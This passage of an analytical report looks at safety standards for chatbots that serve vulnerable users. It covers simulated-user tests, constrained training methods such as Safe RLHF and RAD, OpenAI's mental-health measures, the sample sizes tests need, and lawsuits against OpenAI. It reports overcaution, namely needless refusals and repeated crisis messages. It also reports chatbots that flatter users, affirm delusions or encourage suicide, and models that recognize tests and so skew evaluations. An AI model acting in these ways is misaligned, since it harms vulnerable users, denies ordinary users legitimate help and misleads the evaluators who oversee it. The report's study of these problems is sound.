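None of these studies compares a model's treatment of simulated users with its treatment of matched real people during a crisis. That would be the most convincing test of a simulator, but researchers could hardly arrange it ethically. They could instead hide the later part of a donated transcript, use the earlier part to simulate the person, and check whether the simulated user's messages and the chatbot's failures resemble the real ones.

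### From test scores to people harmed

Even a perfect simulator would not reveal how many people a model harms. For users with a given vulnerability, that number is roughly

$$H=N\times c\times f\times d$$

where $N$ is the number of such users, $c$ is the share who have a conversation like the one tested, $f$ is the chance that the model fails in it, and $d$ is the chance that a failure leads to real harm. A test with simulated users estimates only $f$, and under artificial conditions.

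As an invented example, suppose that 840,000 people a week show signs of psychosis or mania and that a model fails in 30% of simulated conversations. If half of these people have a conversation like the simulated ones, the model fails just as often in real life, and one failure in ten leads to harm, then the model harms 12,600 people a week. If only 5% have such a conversation, the real failure rate is half as high, and one failure in a hundred leads to harm, then it harms 63. The 30% failure rate in simulations is compatible with both figures. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) similarly finds, in another field, that simulated users are believable enough to suggest possible failures but not accurate enough to estimate how common something is.

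Comparing two models takes much less information, because $N$, $c$ and $d$, though unknown, may be about the same for both and cancel out. If so, a new model that fails half as often as the old one with the same simulated users should harm about half as many of the real people they represent. This holds only if the simulation distorts both models' failure rates by the same proportion, which is doubtful if the new model is better at recognizing tests or its developer has trained it on similar simulated users.

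Comparing one model's results across user profiles also shows a developer where to look for failures. If the model does well with simulated depressed users and badly with simulated manic users who want approval for a risky plan, clinicians and people who have had manic episodes can read the conversations with the manic users and decide whether the failures are real. The comparison doesn't depend on how common such users are. It works less well for ranking profiles by harm, since the simulator may play some conditions more convincingly than others.

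The remaining quantities have to come from real use. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a simulation for testing medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. Its developers based the user profiles on real conversations, and local teams checked them. Real conversations were still longer and more varied than the simulated ones, and the developers concluded that someone must keep monitoring the chatbots after release. For mental health, monitoring would also have to track what happens to people outside the chat.

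## A minimum standard of safety for every user

To turn a failure rate into a standard, a developer has to decide how much failure is too much. The developer can set a limit on harm for each kind of user, rather than giving rare users extra weight, and then make the model as good as possible for everyone within that limit. Building codes similarly let a builder choose any design that meets the fire rules, and those rules apply even if the average tenant worries little about fire.

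### Limits instead of weights

Let $V(\pi)$ be the average quality of model $\pi$'s answers over all users, and let $H_g(\pi)$ again be the average harm to users of kind $g$. The developer's problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H_g(\pi)\le\tau_g\ \text{ for every } g$$

where $\tau_g$ is the limit for that kind of user. The size of a group doesn't appear in its limit, so a group of 0.07% gets the same protection as one of 50%. A weighted sum, $V(\pi)-\sum_g\lambda_g H_g(\pi)$, instead puts a price $\lambda_g$ on harm to each group. Maximin, applied to harm, minimizes $\max_g H_g(\pi)$ and ignores average quality.

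Suppose a developer has three candidate models, and each serves users in a manic episode worse than any other group. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Average quality | Harmful replies per 10,000 conversations with manic users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 200 |
| B | 78 | 8 |
| C | 70 | 5 |

With a limit of 10 per 10,000, the developer rules out A and picks B. With maximin, the developer picks C, which lowers quality for everyone by eight points to prevent three harmful replies in 10,000. With the weighted sum, the developer could pick any of the three. If manic users have 0.07% of conversations, the developer picks B when one harmful reply counts as much as a one-point loss of quality in anywhere from 149,000 to 38 million conversations.

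A well-chosen penalty for harm can therefore lead to the same model as a limit, but only until the options change. With a penalty of 200,000, the developer picks B. If a popular new feature then raises A's quality to 90, the developer picks A under the same penalty, but the limit still rules A out because it is as dangerous to manic users as before.

Limits also have drawbacks. Once a model is within the limit, the developer has no further reason to reduce harm, because a model with nine harmful replies per 10,000 counts as no worse than a model with one. Penalizing harm below the limit as well solves this. A harder problem arises if no available model meets every limit. Under maximin, the developer could still choose the least bad model, but a developer who enforces the limits has to delay the release or restrict what the model does.

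A limit can also block a very large benefit to most people to reduce harm very slightly, which was Harsanyi's complaint about maximin. The complaint is weaker here because the limit matters only while a model exceeds it, but the complaint is still a good reason not to set the limit at zero.

### Limiting the whole distribution of harm

Researchers already train models under a limit on average harm. Safe RLHF, a method from Dai and colleagues, trains two models on human comparisons, one to score how helpful an answer is and the other to score how harmful it is. It then trains the language model to maximize helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a threshold.

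Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that an average can hide rare disasters. As an invented example, take the costs of ten answers from an original model and from two candidates to replace it:

| Model | Costs, lowest first | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 8 | 2.4 |
| First candidate | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 20 | 2.0 |
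| Second candidate | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 | 1.7 |

Both candidates have a lower average cost than the original, but the first one's worst answer is far worse than the original's. A stricter test compares the models at every quantile. Let $c_\pi(q)$ be the model's cost at quantile $q$, so 90% of its answers have a cost of at most $c_\pi(0.9)$. The new model passes if $c_\pi(q)\le c_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ at every $q$, where "ref" stands for the original. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Only the second candidate passes.

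Since training can't easily enforce a condition at every quantile, Chittepu and colleagues use a single number instead. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), maximizes helpfulness subject to

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(c_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-c_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa$$

The left side adds up the improvements over the original model, and $\kappa$ is the improvement that the developer requires. The weights $w(q)$ set how much each quantile of the distribution counts. Putting all the weight on the top tenth gives a constraint based on CVaR.

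Training repeats four steps:

1. The chat model writes two answers to each prompt in a batch, and the cost model scores them.
2. The algorithm sorts the scores into quantiles and compares them with the original model's.
3. It adjusts the chat model to make helpful answers more likely and to lower the cost quantiles.
4. It raises the weight on the constraint if the total improvement is below $\kappa$, and lowers it if the improvement is above $\kappa$.

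The formula counts improvements but ignores deteriorations. With equal weights, the first candidate in the example scores 1.6 and the second 0.7. If $\kappa$ is 1, the constraint therefore accepts the first, despite its disastrous answer, and rejects the second, which is at least as safe everywhere. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying the constraint doesn't prove dominance, but report that the deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth reverses the result, giving the first candidate a score of 0 and the second 3.

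The choice of weights also affected the experimental results. The researchers used RAD to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with seven different weightings. According to the cost model, 55% of the model's answers were safe before any of the safety training, 93% were safe after Safe RLHF, and between 88% and 97% were safe after RAD, depending on the weighting. The CVaR weighting did best, while equal weights and a weighting that targeted a single quantile did slightly worse than Safe RLHF. The cost model had also guided the training, so this was not an independent test. On harmful requests from a separate benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the most successful version of RAD won 30% of its comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 21% and tied the rest.

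RAD pools the costs of all prompts, so it protects against the worst answers and not on behalf of the worst-served users. Harm to 0.07% of users could double without visibly changing any quantile of the pooled distribution. The cost model also scores the text alone, whoever receives it. To turn RAD into a minimum standard for every kind of user, a developer would need a cost that takes the user into account and a separate comparison for each group:

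$$c_{\pi,g}(q)\le c_{\mathrm{ref},g}(q)\quad\text{for every } q \text{ and every } g$$

A sensible rule for updates would be that no kind of user may face a worse spread of harm than before. This rule would have ruled out the GPT-4o update of April 2025 if the tests had included users whom flattery endangers. But it only compares the new model with the current one, so a developer whose current model is dangerous also needs an absolute limit on harm.

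Very low limits are also hard to reach through training, because a model learns directly only from answers it produces during training, and it produces fewer bad ones as it improves. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a very small model that completed the phrase "This man is a". Standard training quickly made offensive completions rarer, then made little further progress. When a second model learned to find offensive completions for use in training, their probability fell much further, with almost no change in the average reward. A similar search could look for messages and replies that endanger a particular kind of user, provided the score it relied on could recognize them.

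### How OpenAI approximates a standard

A developer can approximate a minimum standard without solving a constrained optimization problem. The measures OpenAI described in October 2025 cover most of what such a standard needs. The company added principles to its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. These principles require a model to respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and detect indirect signs of suicide risk. More detailed internal guides describe good and bad answers for each kind of sensitive conversation.

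More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the work, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the models' replies. In one published example of the intended style, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down and asks whether the user could talk to a friend or a doctor.

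OpenAI also routes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. In effect, this applies a stricter limit to a small share of conversations, so ordinary users keep the model they chose, but it works only when the system detects that a conversation is sensitive. For later releases, the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. It didn't announce a failure rate that would stop a release, so the tests don't yet set a limit.

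The rise from 27% to 92% in the share of answers that met OpenAI's guidelines on difficult mental health conversations means that failures fell by 89%. OpenAI's estimates for real traffic and the clinicians' ratings show smaller improvements:

| Area | Fall in failures on the hard test | Estimated fall in real traffic | Fall in undesired answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
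| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | about 80% | 42% |

The first two columns compare the updated GPT-5 with its predecessor, while the clinicians compared it with an older model, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the rest. Still, progress on psychosis and mania looks much greater on the automated hard test than in real traffic.

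A hard test can exaggerate progress if testers build it from conversations that an old model handled badly, because almost any different model will do better on them, even one that is no safer overall. A hard test also can't measure the real failure rate, which depends on how often hard cases occur. Suppose a model fails in 8% of hard conversations and 0.1% of easy ones. It fails in about 0.18% of real conversations with distressed users if 1% of them are hard, and in about 4% if half are.

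Disagreement among clinicians limits how strict a standard can be. The clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose that every answer is either acceptable or not, and that each clinician independently misjudges the same share of answers. An agreement rate of 74% then implies that each clinician is wrong about 15% of the time. If one clinician graded each answer, even a perfect model would appear to fail about 15% of the time. A limit of one failure in 10,000 is therefore meaningful only for flagrant failures that nearly every clinician would recognize, such as encouraging suicide. For subtler faults, a developer can set a looser limit and have several clinicians grade each answer.

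### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose a model fails a certain kind of user in a fraction $p$ of conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

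The approximation holds for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$.

| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

SIM-VAIL ran three conversations for each combination of simulated user and chatbot. That is reasonable for comparing averages, but a chatbot that passed all three could still fail that kind of user more than half the time. Even a chatbot with a perfect score on 1,000 conversations, about the size of each OpenAI test, could still fail in three of every 1,000.

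To pass such a test reliably, a model must fail much less often than the limit allows. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 conversations without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 285,000 conversations. The developer could allow one failure, but would then need about 47,000 conversations to establish the same limit.

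The number of conversations needed grows with the number of kinds of user. Thirty kinds would take 900,000 conversations, or about 1.9 million if the developer wanted 95% confidence that the model met all thirty limits at once. Language models can produce conversations on this scale, but more conversations don't help much if they resemble one another. In an extreme case, if a tester generated 30,000 conversations from 30 profiles and every conversation with the same profile turned out the same way, the test would provide only as much evidence as 30 independent conversations, and the upper bound would be 9.5%.

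If the judge misses half of all failures, the developer needs to test twice as many conversations. False alarms are easier to handle. A judge that wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000 would flag about 30 in a test of 30,000 conversations with no real failures, and clinicians could read all the flagged ones.

Real use would supply enough conversations much faster. If 840,000 people a week show signs of psychosis or mania and each has one relevant conversation, the product reaches 30,000 such conversations in about six hours. But a model exactly at the limit of one failure in 10,000 would fail 84 of these people every week. A developer could limit the damage by first releasing the model to 1% of users, which would produce 30,000 relevant conversations in about 25 days, with about three failures if the model is at the limit. This works only if the developer can find those conversations and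 recognize the failures in them. It also exposes people to a model whose safety is still uncertain, so the developer should run a simulated test first.

### What protection costs everyone else

The easiest way to meet a limit on harm is to refuse more often. In U-SafeBench, the model that refused the largest share of dangerous requests also refused about 30% of the harmless ones. Some of those refusals might matter little, but others would deprive a patient of medical information or a worried parent of advice.

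Zhao and colleagues note that methods for reducing rare bad outputs usually lower average performance, but training experiments suggest that a developer can avoid part of this loss. In the RAD experiments, the CVaR weighting produced the largest share of safe answers, about 97%, but its answers tended to score lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF's. Three other weightings raised the share of safe answers from Safe RLHF's 93% to about 96% with little or no loss of helpfulness. The experiments used one small model, and a reward model, not users, scored helpfulness.

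How much a standard burdens ordinary users also depends on what it forbids. A rule against confirming that a user is a prophet barely affects them, because hardly anyone benefits from the confirmation, and a novelist can still ask for a character who believes he is a prophet. A rule against explaining roulette odds would protect some gamblers but withhold useful information from students and other gamblers. Strict limits are best suited to replies that are dangerous to some people and of little value to anyone.

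Crisis messages seem harmless because each one costs so little. But a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary users each week would, if its mistakes were random, flag 41% of them at least once a year:

$$1-0.99^{52}\approx 0.41$$

Needless crisis messages would probably go repeatedly to the same people, such as crime writers, nurses and users with a dark sense of humour. These users may learn to ignore the messages, even in a real crisis.

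Distressed users can also feel dismissed. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years may already know the helpline number and want to describe a bad night without getting a scripted reply. If the model keeps repeating the number, this person may stop confiding in it or take the same questions to a less careful product. OpenAI's compliance scores can't measure how often this happens, because an answer can meet every guideline and still feel cold. Users' ratings would help, because people are good judges of whether they felt heard, even though their approval is a poor guide to whether a model should confirm a delusion.

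Adults also have a claim to decide for themselves, even when the choice is risky, a principle known as the dignity of risk. A person may want blunt advice about leaving a secure job or stopping a treatment that has bad side effects. The claim is strongest when the person understands the risk and bears most of it. It gives developers a reason to limit what a model encourages or misrepresents while still letting it give adults accurate information that they might use unwisely.

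These costs can have limits too. Let $F_g(\pi)$ be the share of conversations in which the model needlessly refuses, or needlessly redirects, a user of kind $g$. A more complete standard is

$$\max_{\pi}\ V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H_g(\pi)\le\tau_g\ \text{ and }\ F_g(\pi)\le\rho_g\ \text{ for every } g$$

where $\rho_g$ is the highest acceptable rate of needless refusals. The second limit has to apply to vulnerable users as well as to everyone else. Otherwise a developer could protect people with bipolar disorder by refusing to discuss anything important with them. If no model meets both limits, the developer has to loosen one of them, and should say publicly which one and why.

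### What American liability law requires

No American law sets a limit of this kind for chat models, but injured users and their families can sue. Under the thin-skull rule, a wrongdoer must pay for the full harm to a victim, even if an ordinary person would have suffered much less. In an 1891 Wisconsin case, a schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate's shin, and the classmate lost the use of the leg because of an earlier injury. The state's supreme court held that someone who commits such a wrong is responsible for all the resulting harm, even if no one could have foreseen it. Many courts apply the rule to mental conditions as well as physical ones.

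Therefore, if a court found that a chatbot's maker had wrongfully encouraged a user's delusion, the maker couldn't reduce the damages by pointing out that most people would have laughed at the same reply. But the rule applies only after the victim has shown that the defendant did something wrong and that this caused an injury, so a company isn't liable just because a harmless answer reached a fragile person. Courts also usually subtract harm the victim would have suffered anyway, which matters greatly if the victim was already ill. And where the injury is purely emotional, they often ask how an ordinary person would have reacted, unless the defendant knew that the victim was especially sensitive. That exception could be important if a product stores a user's diagnosis.

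Product-liability law has a separate approach to rare reactions, developed largely in cases about allergies to cosmetics and medicines. A manufacturer generally has to warn of an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it and wouldn't expect the danger, but not of a reaction unique to one person. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, adds that the number need not be large if the harm is severe. By analogy, a lawyer could argue that hundreds of thousands of users with signs of psychosis or mania are a substantial number, even though they are only 0.07% of the total. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on warnings. People with a nut allergy can read a label and avoid nuts, but a person in a first manic episode has no reason to think a warning about mania applies to them.

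Claims of defective design, such as those in Michael Lines's suit, can depend on whether a product's risks outweigh its benefits. This test resembles adding up welfare across all users, since benefits to many can outweigh serious harm to a few. The law thus tends to judge a design by its effects on people in general, while basing damages on the harm to the particular victim.

### The suits by states and families

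In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over harm to users. Its complaint has ten counts, including two for product liability, two for negligence and four for deceptive or unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The state wants civil penalties and an order to stop the company from collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

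On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states coordinated the suits and share the same lawyers, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include encouraging suicide and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage violence. The states also cite the models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (*States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026). Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* points out that the courts have yet to consider these allegations.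 California sued on 16 November, but *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes a case about models that went rogue, not about vulnerable users.

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that twelve of the suits by families and injured users be coordinated in one court, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Coordination makes trial preparation more efficient, but it doesn't decide whether any of these claims is true.

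A separate federal case is going ahead over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause the suit in favor of the related state cases. The judge was deciding which court should hear the claims and did not rule on whether OpenAI caused the deaths.

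Two of the newer suits show why a standard can't rely on a list of diagnoses. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that the chatbot convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. If that is right, limits for users with a known illness would not have covered him, although a limit for all minors would have. The other suit concerns a woman with epilepsy. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports her parents' claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Very few users take such medicine, but a model could decline to design these schedules for anyone and refer people to the doctor who prescribed it, with little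 inconvenience to other users.

In another case, a woman has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it could not have known is weaker for risks to vulnerable users as a group than for one man's crime. OpenAI has published an estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, so it can't easily claim that it didn't expect to have such users, even if it couldn't identify them individually.

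If the suits succeeded, their effect on developers would depend on what the courts ordered. A company that owed damages could pay them and leave the product unchanged if it earned enough, while an order to change the product would leave less room for that choice. The states' deception claims create a different incentive, because a company can also avoid deceiving people by promising less about safety. Publishing failure rates for each kind of user, with the upper bounds, would help consumers more than a general assurance of safety. But it would also give plaintiffs evidence that the developer knew about the remaining failures, which may discourage companies from measuring them. People who needed an answer but got a refusal rarely have grounds to sue, so fear of liability is likely to reduce harmful replies more reliably than needless refusals.
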